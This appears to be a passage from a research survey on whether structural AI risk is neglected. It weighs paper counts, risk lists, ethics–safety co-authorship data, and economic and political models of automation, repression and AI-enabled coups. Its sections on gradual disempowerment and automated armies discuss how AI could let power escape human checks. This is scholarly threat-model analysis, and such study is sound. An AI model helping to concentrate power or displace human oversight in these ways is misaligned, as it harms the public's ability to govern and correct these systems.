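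The count was also incomplete. A coding error left some relevant papers out of the first version, which Delaney and colleagues then corrected. A month later, Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented on a post about the study, Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024). He said that the data still lacked about half of the company's interpretability output for the period. Delaney replied that the search had missed these papers because their titles didn't contain the right keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. He chose not to add them because adding missing papers for only one company would have been inconsistent.

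Interpretability has a settled name and a few well-known teams. If a keyword search can still miss half of one company's work on it, a search for structural risk research could easily miss a larger share, because that topic goes by many names.

Some reviews use methods that are very unlikely to find structural work. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from a November 2023 search. Their main search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and they excluded papers that didn't show a clear need for safe algorithms. A political scientist writing about AI and state power might use none of those words and would be unlikely to propose an algorithm. The review sorted risks into eight types, all of them technical, such as noisy data, adversarial attacks and unsafe exploration.

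The earliest counts found little research on policy. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 and found no significant amount of work on AI policy before 2018. They ranked the journals that published the most technical and ethics papers, but found too few governance papers to do the same for governance. Some of today's apparent neglect may therefore reflect how young the subject is.

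### Structural risks in lists of AI risks

Structural risks are much more prominent in general lists of AI risks. The 2026 edition of *The AI risk repository* covers 74 documents that propose such lists, including academic papers, preprints and government reports. The table shows how many of these documents mention each of several risks, and what share of all the individual risks listed each one makes up.

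| Risk | Share of documents | Share of listed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 49% | 7% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 4% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
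| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |

The last six rows are the closest to structural risk and make up about 17% of the listed risks. All forms of malicious use, including disinformation and fraud, make up about 16%, so by this measure structural risk gets roughly as much attention as misuse.

The lists also differ on whether anyone intends the harm. They present about 35% of the risks in the "centralised power" category as intentional and 33% as unintentional, and leave the intent unclear for the rest. Separating deliberate power grabs from gradual concentration of power would therefore be difficult even with the full text of every document.

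The 41% differs from the conference count largely because a document can count towards it by mentioning power concentration in one sentence, whereas the conference count gives each paper one primary topic. The repository also leaves out documents that cover only one category of risk, so it would omit a paper entirely about gradual disempowerment.

These figures show that people who think broadly about AI risks have often thought of structural ones, so the subject is not neglected in the sense of being obscure. It is more plausible that few of the many people who name these risks go on to study them.

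Public policy seems to neglect at least two of the same risks. CSET used a language model to compare more than 950 documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, with the repository's categories. The least covered categories were AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The last is close to the central worry about gradual disempowerment.

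According to the MIT AI Risk Repository website, most of the AGORA documents come from the US federal government, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The website also reports that the language model tended to mark risks as covered when they weren't really. True coverage is therefore probably even lower than the low scores suggest.

### Preprints, books and forum posts

Even a well-funded subject can have very few conference papers. AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that nobody can trust, has two papers among Silva and Oduro's 69,290, and Delaney and colleagues found none from the three companies. Yet Coefficient Giving has committed more than $70 million to Redwood Research, the lab best known for developing the approach. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together have 28 papers, fewer than the 46 in the safety topics closest to structural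 risk, but few people would conclude from these counts that structural risk is less neglected.

The explanation is that much AI safety research appears only as preprints or blog posts, as Juric and colleagues had already noted in 2020. The problem is probably worse for structural risk, because its researchers come from more fields and have less reason to attend a machine-learning conference. Six of the works that shaped the subject appeared in these places:

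- Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on structural risk: Lawfare, a website about law and national security
- Christiano's *What failure looks like*: the AI Alignment Forum
- Critch and Russell's *TASRA*: a preprint
- Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk: a philosophy journal
- Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups*: a report from Forethought
- Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment: a machine-learning conference

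Only the last could appear in Silva and Oduro's data, and it got there through a track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results. Six well-known works are not a random sample, and lesser-known research may appear in different places. But if about five-sixths of structural research were missing from these conferences, the true total would be about six times what a perfect search of them would find.

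Adding preprints and forum posts would create another problem, because there is no agreed minimum for what counts as a piece of research. Delaney and colleagues included Anthropic's short interpretability updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered just as good. Someone counting structural research would face this choice constantly. A forum post might be a careful 30-page argument or a few paragraphs of speculation, and either would count as one item, the same as a book that took five years to write.

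A count of papers, like a headcount, ignores quality. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that counting papers wasn't a good way to compare research inside and outside the large AI companies. The same objection applies to comparisons between fields. One paper that explains when governments stop serving people they no longer need could be worth more than 20 that only warn that this might happen.

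Silva and Oduro's data end in 2025, the year the gradual disempowerment paper appeared. A researcher who read it that spring and started a project would probably not have published a conference paper before 2026, so any growth the paper inspired would be largely missing from the 2.1%.

Citations could show some of that growth, wherever the later work was published. Longterm Wiki lists 49 citations of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and labels two of them influential. This is weak evidence, because the page is undated and doesn't list the citing works, and the current number may be much higher. Still, almost any academic paper mainly about gradual disempowerment would cite the original, and many papers that cite it probably do so only in passing. There were therefore probably at most a few dozen academic papers mainly about the topic when the citations were counted.

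## Does AI ethics research already cover structural risk?

AI ethics researchers have studied parts of structural risk for years, especially the power of large technology companies. They have written much less about what happens if companies and governments no longer need people's work, which is the main worry about gradual disempowerment. Ethics and safety researchers also rarely work together, so each group can easily miss the other's work.

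### Two accounts of the field

Two papers seem to disagree about how much attention AI ethics pays to structural problems. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) argued in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* that the field largely neglected "systemic risks" (roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risks) and mostly looked for technical fixes and for someone to hold responsible.

Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used AI to target political messages. The public and regulators focused on its illegal use of personal data. Punishing that offence does nothing about the wider practice of using AI to target voters, which can continue with legally obtained data.

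They also imagined an AI system that forecasts a 20% fall in maize yields in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. The forecast is accurate and nobody misuses it. But growers who see it hoard their maize, prices rise, and poor people elsewhere go hungry.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers mainly deal with the social and systemic effects of AI systems in use. Ethics researchers also examined effects on working conditions in much more detail than safety researchers did.

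Their collection includes 1,775 ethics papers from 2018 to July 2025, all from AIES and FAccT, the two main AI ethics conferences. To compare these with 1,780 safety papers, they searched for words that were much more common in one field than the other. One of them also read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels, chosen from a list of 60 risks for ethics papers and 56 for safety papers. Nobody independently checked the labelling, so small differences between label counts mean little.

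The two papers conflict less than they seem to, partly because they use different evidence. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues relied on reviews of ethics guidelines and didn't count research papers. AIES and FAccT had also met only twice by 2019, so most of the papers in the later collection didn't exist yet.

The two papers also use "systemic" differently. For Schim van der Loeff and colleagues, a risk is systemic if no individual can be held accountable for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the word more loosely, for effects on society that include algorithmic bias. Their comparison of words also shows only that ethics papers focus more on society than safety papers do, which is an easy standard to meet when so many safety papers are about technical robustness.

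The labels provide a better test. These are the counts for bias and for the risks closest to this subject:

| Risk | Ethics papers | Share of 1,775 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 | 47% |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 | 9% |
| People unable to challenge automated decisions | 97 | 5% |
| Corporate capture of governance and regulation | 75 | 4% |
| Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers | 22 | 1% |
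| Job displacement, wage polarisation and mass unemployment | 15 | 0.8% |
| Deskilling and over-automation | 9 | 0.5% |

The two most common labels in the table fit the 2019 description well. Someone who finds that a hiring system is biased can usually name the company that should fix it, and research on liability is about whom to hold responsible. Bias can also have structural causes, but research can measure bias without studying them.

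Still, "largely neglects" is too strong for corporate power, since the 75 papers on corporate capture probably outnumber the academic papers mainly about gradual disempowerment. Safety researchers do somewhat better by the same method, with 114 papers (6.4%) labelled "accumulative systemic risks". That is about three times the share of safety papers that Silva and Oduro classed as near structural risk in their conference count, probably because this collection includes work from governance and forecasting groups and allows three labels per paper.

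### Why each side can think a topic is neglected

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search reduced these to 11,831, and a language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442. Of those, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

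They then calculated homophily, measured here as the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same field. It was 83.1%, compared with about 50% if co-authors were paired at random from two groups of roughly equal size.

The 83.1% figure probably makes the fields look more separate than they are. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both fields. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. For every link between the fields, there were therefore about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. Links within a field then make up 4.9 ÷ 5.9, or 83%, of the total, which matches the reported figure without a third group for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned these authors to one field or left them out, but it is unclear which.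 If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the more specialised half of these researchers.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. (The paper's abstract attributes over 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors.) When they shuffled the field labels at random, the top 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing many papers with many colleagues, as in any field, so it is little evidence that the links between safety and ethics are unusually fragile.

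A moderate divide remains between safety and ethics researchers. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected that closely, so ethics researchers are not especially close to one another either.

Even a moderate divide can make a topic seem more neglected than it is, because people usually judge how crowded a topic is from the colleagues and papers they know. Suppose 30 safety researchers and 30 ethics researchers study how AI companies influence regulators, and each group knows of only five people in the other. Both groups will estimate that 35 people work on the topic, when there are 60. If the groups also use different names for the topic, a keyword search won't correct the mistake.

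Citations in the text give some idea of who reads whose work, which co-authorship doesn't show. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score the full text of 3,536 AI ethics and safety papers for how far they engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. A person checked 272 of the scores, and agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for combining concerns. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 163 papers, or 4.6%, went beyond passing mentions or narrow technical overlap.

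Much of this separation is harmless, since someone who studies noisy training data has little reason to discuss ethics. It matters more for topics that both fields share, such as the concentration of AI power, which about 25 of the 163 papers dealt with.

Research on structural risk is especially easy to split between AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller listed "job automation" and "power asymmetry" as ethics keywords, and "AI arms race" and "loss of control" as safety keywords. A paper on how a race between AI companies speeds up job automation would match both lists and be counted among the 9.5% of papers that are mixed.

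### Corporate power

The two literatures are closest on corporate power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) takes a human-rights approach to a few companies' control over computing power, data and AI models. Workers, smaller firms and governments can come to depend on these companies and find it hard to stop. The harm is greatest when people cannot understand a decision, have it reviewed, negotiate its terms or switch to another provider. Its proposed remedy is to make these options available in practice, mainly by connecting existing EU laws on data protection, competition, platform work and AI.

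*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks from a safety perspective, describes nearly the same dependence, in which people might need AI systems controlled by a handful of companies to take part in society. But it also describes a longer-term risk, that power could become concentrated in companies or governments in a way that would be nearly impossible to reverse.

The time horizon affects which remedies look adequate. A right to have a decision reviewed is useful only while a court can enforce it against the company. Researchers who fear a permanent concentration of power therefore also want several institutions to have access to the most powerful models. Legal remedies could still help with the longer-term risk, because a company that faces effective courts and regulators today is less likely to become too powerful for them later.

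Some experts already treat the two concerns as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in a Delphi study, which collects opinions over several rounds. It puts "power centralization" and the unfair distribution of benefits in a single category. One comment in that category, which could have come from an ethics researcher, says that poorer countries are vulnerable because AI resources are concentrated in richer ones. Another, which could have come from a disempowerment researcher, describes people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, until they think less critically and the owners gain influence.

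### Labour displacement

The two literatures differ most on jobs. Ethics researchers have paid more attention to how AI changes work than to job losses. Of the ethics papers whose remedies Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh categorised, 59 dealt with working conditions, including those of people who label data, while nine dealt with job displacement and how to share productivity gains.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that people who produce the data AI companies use could get better terms now by bargaining as a group. It draws on work on "data labour" by Li and colleagues at FAccT in 2023, which treats producing this data as a kind of work and looks for ways to give the people who do it more power.

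Kulveit and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when AI could do nearly all the work people do. Their remedies include limits on AI ownership of assets and taxes on AI revenue to support human participation in the economy.

Collective bargaining works when the other side needs something from the people bargaining. For example, writers who refuse to license their work can put pressure on an AI company that needs new writing to train its models. If the company can generate equally useful training data itself, their refusal puts little pressure on it. The ethics remedy could therefore fail in the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. It might still help if people used their leverage while they had it, for instance to win a lasting share of AI profits.

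These findings concern only AI ethics. Economists have studied automation for much longer, so finding only 15 ethics papers on displacement doesn't show that scholars in general have ignored it.

### A say in public decisions

Ethics research on government usually starts with a system that officials already use. One example in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection is Radiya-Dixit and Neff's 2023 audit of how the police use facial recognition. Other researchers study recourse, meaning a person's ability to find out why a system refused them something and what would change the result. This research is about the present, and its usual remedies are audits, explanations and appeals.

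*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is about short-sighted policymaking as a cause of disempowerment, and is set around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible end point in which AI systems run the state effectively but citizens have no real influence. Their remedies include requiring human oversight of critical decisions and tracking how much influence people still have.

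An audit of individual decisions could miss this problem. An AI-run benefits office could make accurate, unbiased decisions, explain every refusal, and let claimants appeal. It could then pass every test in the previous examples even if voters no longer had any influence over who qualifies for benefits or how much they receive.

But disempowerment researchers could also learn from ethics research. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenarios, society drifts towards catastrophe with little organised opposition, although people have often resisted technologies or changed how institutions used them. Ethics researchers have more experience with this side of the problem. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, 290 ethics papers covered ways to involve affected people in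 design, while almost none of the safety papers did.

### A new name or a new question?

Ethics scholars can reasonably say that structural risk is partly a new name for their subject. They were writing about corporate capture, surveillance and dependence on technology companies well before "gradual disempowerment" became a term. Safety researchers also aren't the only ones to write about the most extreme outcomes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* cites a paper that Dominic Leggett presented at AIES in 2021, whose title links superintelligence and corporate capitalism to the end of humanity.

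AI ethics research has also borrowed ideas from AI governance. In 2019, Schim van der Loeff and colleagues brought structural risk into a discussion of AI ethics, taking part of the concept from Dafoe's research agenda on AI governance.

The argument over names is partly about resources. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint in AI ethics that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent from people AI already harms. An ethics scholar who sees a familiar topic return under a new name, with new funders, may reasonably suspect that this is happening again.

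The disempowerment literature mainly adds the question of whether institutions will keep serving people they no longer need. Ethics researchers seldom ask this directly, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers mostly left it to safety researchers to ask what a world after AGI would look like.

Existing ethics research may still help to explain gradual disempowerment, because some of it studies people who already have little leverage over the institutions that govern them. Owens and colleagues, for example, studied people under compulsory immigration surveillance in the US for a 2025 FAccT paper. Many people in that position can't vote, so their experience is some evidence of how a government treats those it has little reason to please. The analogy is only partial, because the government still depends on its other residents.

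Ethics research adds little to the narrow count, because few of these papers name structural risk as their subject. It matters more for the middle count, where papers labeled as covering corporate capture, job displacement or deskilling would add at most 99, or about 13 a year. The true number is lower if some papers have more than one of these labels or touch on the topic only briefly. Adding them to the 143 ethics papers near structural topics in Silva and Oduro's count could count some papers twice, because both collections draw on AIES and FAccT. Of the 99, at most 24 are about job displacement or deskilling, the topics closest to what happens when people's work is no longer needed.

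## Do economics, political science and other older fields already cover it?

Researchers in older fields have studied most steps of the gradual disempowerment argument, but they have usually studied one step at a time and assumed that people still do most of the work. Since 2025 a few economists have dropped that assumption, and some of their conclusions are very close to those of Kulveit and colleagues. Whether structural risk looks neglected depends heavily on how much of this literature counts as research on it.

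80,000 Hours contrasts the many people who work on power concentration in general with the few dozen who work on AI-driven power concentration. The distinction matters little if both kinds happen in the same way, because the few dozen are then part of a large field. But if AI concentrates power differently, much of that field's work won't help.

Some work in older fields will clearly apply. A competition lawyer who blocks a merger between two cloud companies limits private power whether or not the companies sell AI. But many existing safeguards work because large projects need many people, who can object, leak or quit. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours expects AI workforces to reduce the need for people. Research on whistleblowing, for example, would be less useful for a company with almost no human staff. The best test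 of an older field is therefore whether its findings would still hold if the powerful no longer needed other people's cooperation.

### Why institutions serve people

Economic historians study the first of the six claims, that societal systems roughly serve human interests. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson surveyed technologies from the plough to AI and concluded that progress doesn't automatically make most people richer. Whether it does depends on workers' power to bargain and strike, and on whether machines replace them or make them more productive. They expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to create a workless future, so they stopped short of the case that most worries disempowerment researchers.

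Political scientists have long studied the second claim, that institutions serve people because they rely on them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues instead that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Handouts alone would not have worked, because elites could have stopped them once the danger had passed, whereas the vote gave people lasting influence over redistribution.

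If Tilly is right, people lose leverage as soon as AI can do their work and generate the state's revenue. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, unemployed people keep some leverage as long as they can credibly threaten to revolt, so a government that wanted to ignore them would also need a way to suppress them.

Oil states offer evidence on what happens when a government needs its taxpayers less. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reports that researchers had published hundreds of studies on the political effects of resource wealth since 2001. An earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. Other political scientists think particular events in the Middle East and North Africa, rather than a general effect of oil, explain much of the link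 between oil and the survival of these regimes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although its citizens still work and pay taxes.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse" extends this research to AI. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains it, every industry could resemble resource extraction, because owners could produce wealth by renting AI workers instead of hiring people.

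Not all writers on AI use the older research carefully. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. But most Saudi and Omani citizens are far from poor by world standards. Their countries better illustrate how people can live comfortably but have little say in how the state is run. A Gulf specialist would have spotted the mistake, which is one practical reason to involve the older fields.

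### Less need for workers and human judgement

Economists have for decades measured labour's share of national income, which reflects one way an economy relies on people. Kulveit and colleagues treat this share as stable in the US, but *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses official data to show that it fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. The paper also estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share. Wages alone therefore can't show whether an economy still depends on workers.

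Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes this to its limit. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, though each task takes a certain amount of computing power, or compute. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work that an economy can grow without, such as arts and crafts. As compute becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. This puts a ceiling on labour's share of income:

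**maximum labour share = human compute ÷ (human compute + AI compute)**

"Human compute" here means the compute needed to replace everyone's work. Suppose human compute is 10 units and the economy has 90 units of AI compute. Labour's share can then be at most 10%. If AI compute grows tenfold, to 900 units, the maximum falls to about 1.1%, even if no one's wages fall. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before AI could do all this work.

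Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh are less optimistic. They write, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if it becomes complete. Economists thus disagree about how well people would live after full automation. They disagree less about labour's share of income, which matters more for whether governments and companies would still need workers.

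Institutions also rely on human judgement, which psychologists have studied by looking at how people use automated advice. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed, those participants did worse at monitoring than participants without one. Researchers have begun to look for similar problems with chatbots. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* cites a 2026 study of "disempowerment patterns" in people's actual use of language models.

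These experiments show that a person can trust a machine too much, but not that a parliament or a ministry would lose the ability to change course. 80,000 Hours worries that AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them. Experiments on individuals can't measure what would happen if thousands of officials used the same adviser. They could all make the same mistake, and the colleagues who might have noticed it would be getting the same advice.

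### Competition, surveillance and persuasion

The fourth claim is that competition drives AI adoption, and that AI systems may follow harmful incentives more ruthlessly than people do. Competition is a standard subject in economics, and some economists now study it in AI markets. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises a chapter by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who argue that high fixed costs, network effects and data advantages push the AI industry towards concentration. Workers in countries that import AI could then lose their jobs and also pay monopoly prices.

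Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after episodes of unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is some of the best direct evidence for any part of the disempowerment argument, because it measures what governments actually did with AI. But the police who used these systems were human, so the study can't show how a state would behave if it also automated its police.

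AI could also make it easier to change what people want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies. A single elite has an incentive to keep the public divided, and easier persuasion through AI leads to that division sooner. Two competing elites can have the opposite incentive, because each may try to create a broad consensus that its rival can't easily overturn. In the model, elites change public opinion for political ends, but Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned about cultural change that no one directs, such as ideas that spread because AI systems can easily reproduce them.

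### Can failure spread from one system to another?

The fifth claim is the hardest to match with an older field. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can run in either direction, in reply to the objection that the three keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to influence laws and attitudes to smoking.

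They also argue that a remedy in one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it for money. That gives the state leverage over them at a time when it needs their work less.

Economists have studied the link from wealth to policy in detail. In Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's 1994 model of lobbying, for instance, interest groups offer policymakers rewards for particular decisions. Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) applies this approach to an economy in which AI replaces all skilled workers and the middle class disappears.

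In Saint-Paul's model, the owners of large firms control policy but want different things. Firms that sell luxuries lose their customers when the middle class disappears, so they may support a basic income or limits on AI. Firms that sell necessities can still sell to everyone, so they have a larger market and can outbid the luxury firms for influence. If lobbying also decides how much to redistribute, the necessity firms can get AI with no redistribution. This is a model of regulatory capture, though the firms capture the whole state rather than one regulator.

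Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, go further and model influence in both directions between the economy and the state. In their basic model, capital owners choose how many tasks to automate. Workers then decide whether to revolt, each guessing how many others will join, and a successful revolt takes the income from capital away from its owners. The chance that the regime survives is:

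**survival probability = (1 ÷ β) × (labour's share of income ÷ capital's share)**

Here β measures how much workers stand to gain from a successful revolt. Suppose β is 2. If labour gets 60% of income and capital gets 40%, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving. If automation reduces labour's share to 50%, the chance falls to 50%. Individual firms ignore this danger when they automate, because each has only a tiny effect on it.

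A state that represents capital owners can restrain automation, redistribute income or repress the workers. Workers need more compensation to accept automation as it advances, so redistribution becomes more expensive. Repression costs a fixed share of output, so it eventually becomes the cheaper choice unless the threat of revolt is weak. Repression also makes further automation safer for the owners. In the long run, the economy automates every task and the state represses the workers.

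The condition for ending up with repression is:

**β > α ÷ [4 × (1 − χ) × (1 − R)]**

In this formula, α is how much workers value public services, R is the share of output that repression costs, and χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds despite repression. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 4, R is 0.65 and χ is 0.05, so the threshold is about 3.0. Because β is 3.25, above the threshold, the state starts with redistribution and later switches to repression. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. If it reduced R to 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 2.1, and a weaker threat of revolt would be enough to cause the switch.

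The model is theoretical and doesn't provide evidence about any real country, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that the state serves capital owners. Acemoglu and colleagues partly relax this assumption by starting one version with a democracy. As capital accumulates, the owners come to prefer a coup, provided the democracy can tax them heavily enough. Adding new kinds of work for people doesn't change the main result either.

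In the model, automation makes revolt more likely because workers have less to lose and more to gain. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to predict and stop unrest, making revolt nearly hopeless. Whether people still had leverage in the years before full automation would depend on which effect is stronger.

### Coups and permanence

Researchers who study coups and regime survival have the most to contribute to the sixth claim, that the loss of influence may be permanent. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination problem in which each soldier wants to be on the winning side, so he tries to guess what the others will do. A few battalions can sometimes succeed by persuading everyone else not to intervene. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

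Much of this research assumes that a coup needs human soldiers. In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what happens when it doesn't. The older findings can still suggest safeguards. If coups fail because many people must cooperate, a government that automates its army could require several independent officials to approve any major action by the machines, which would restore some of the need for cooperation that automation removed.

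The evidence on permanence is much weaker. Every regime that historians have studied depended on human supporters who could grow old, quarrel or change sides. Researchers can study which of those regimes lasted longest, but they have no example of one that didn't need human supporters.

### Coverage claim by claim

The table sets each of the six claims against the older fields closest to it.

| Claim | Older field | What is established | What is missing |
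|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large systems roughly serve people | Economic history | New technology makes most people richer only under some conditions | Any society that didn't need human work |
| 2. They do so because they rely on people | Theories of democracy; the resource curse | Elites have shared power under pressure; oil may help autocracies last | A democracy that stopped needing its citizens |
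| 3. AI weakens that reliance | Economics of automation; psychology of automated advice | Labour's share can fall while wages rise; individuals can trust automated aids too much | When a whole institution can no longer manage without AI |
| 4. Competition drives adoption, and AI follows bad incentives more ruthlessly | Competition economics; surveillance studies | Firms ignore costs they impose on others; some governments buy AI to control unrest | Tests of whether AI follows bad incentives more effectively than people |
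| 5. Failure spreads between systems | Political economy of lobbying; regulatory capture | Firms can turn wealth into political influence | Data on the full loop, and the role of culture |
| 6. The loss may be permanent | Research on coups and regime survival | Coups depend on coordination and are very rare in mature democracies | Whether a regime can last without human supporters |

Older fields cover the second and third claims best. They cover the sixth least, which they don't address directly.

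### Is near-complete replacement missing?

People who consider structural risk neglected can reply that none of these fields studies the situation that matters, in which AI replaces nearly all human labour. That was a fair description of most economics before 2025, with exceptions such as Korinek and Stiglitz, but it is less accurate now.

The volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce grew out of a September 2025 conference at Stanford. The organisers asked participants to suspend disbelief and assume that AI at or beyond the level of the brightest people already existed. The volume has sixteen studies. Going by the editors' summaries, about five deal mainly with something close to structural risk:

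- Athey and Scott Morton on market concentration
- Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh on economies in which AI agents trade with one another
- Restrepo on labour's falling share
- Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig on whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets
- Korinek and Lee Lockwood on how governments could raise taxes when few people earn wages

Most of the other chapters cover subjects such as scientific discovery, how to measure GDP and how firms organise their work. The conference also involved people who would not appear in any count of AI safety staff. Restrepo's chapter alone had three discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, whose comments appear in *Discussion* (2025).

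One economist made much the same argument as Kulveit and colleagues at the same time. The first version of Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) is dated 29 January 2025, as is the revised preprint of the gradual disempowerment paper. He argues that owners of capital and workers have depended on each other throughout history, and that human-level AI and capable robots would end that dependence. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income.

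Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic and sees competition policy as a critical tool against it. He also describes a mechanism that gets less attention elsewhere. People who expect AI to outcompete them may stop learning difficult skills, which would make them easier to replace. His paper clearly belongs in the middle count.

More recently, economists have also considered a future in which people own only a tiny share of the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a human economy that continues alongside an AI economy growing so much faster that the human share of the total approaches zero. Inequality among people might even decline in that future, so a study that tracked only inequality could report an improvement while people's share of the whole economy fell toward zero.

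Political science seems to have moved more slowly. Most of its research on automation concerns ordinary job losses. In a 2022 review that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer concluded that people who lose out to new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. *What is Work For?* (2026) connects work, politics and AI, and draws on this research, including a study of whether people who lose out to automation vote for the radical right. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) is part of a series that brings together political scientists, lawyers and economists, but its theme is again economics.

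The reply is therefore only partly right. Several economists now study near-complete replacement, but most focus on wages and growth rather than on who would hold power. Only a few, including Carvalho, Saint-Paul, and Acemoglu and colleagues, make politics central. On how failure spreads between systems, there is now a formal model of the loop between the economy and the state, but none of the work described here models the economy, the state and culture together.

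### Weighing the older fields

Counting all of economics as work on structural risk would be absurd, but so would ignoring Restrepo because he works in an economics department. A relevance-weighted count avoids both mistakes by giving each whole field a relevance weight, as one would a single paper or grant:

**total effort = (effort in field 1 × weight 1) + (effort in field 2 × weight 2) + …**

The narrow count from the 2025 staff data is 15 FTEs working directly on structural risk. Suppose they get a weight of 100%, and 1,000 economists who study automation, inequality and market power get an average weight of 5%. The weights and the number of economists are invented. The total would be 15 + (1,000 × 0.05) = 65 FTEs, more than four times the narrow count.

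The next table changes one invented figure at a time.

| Economists | Weight | Total, including 15 dedicated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 65 |
| 700 | 5% | 50 |
| 1,400 | 5% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 215 |

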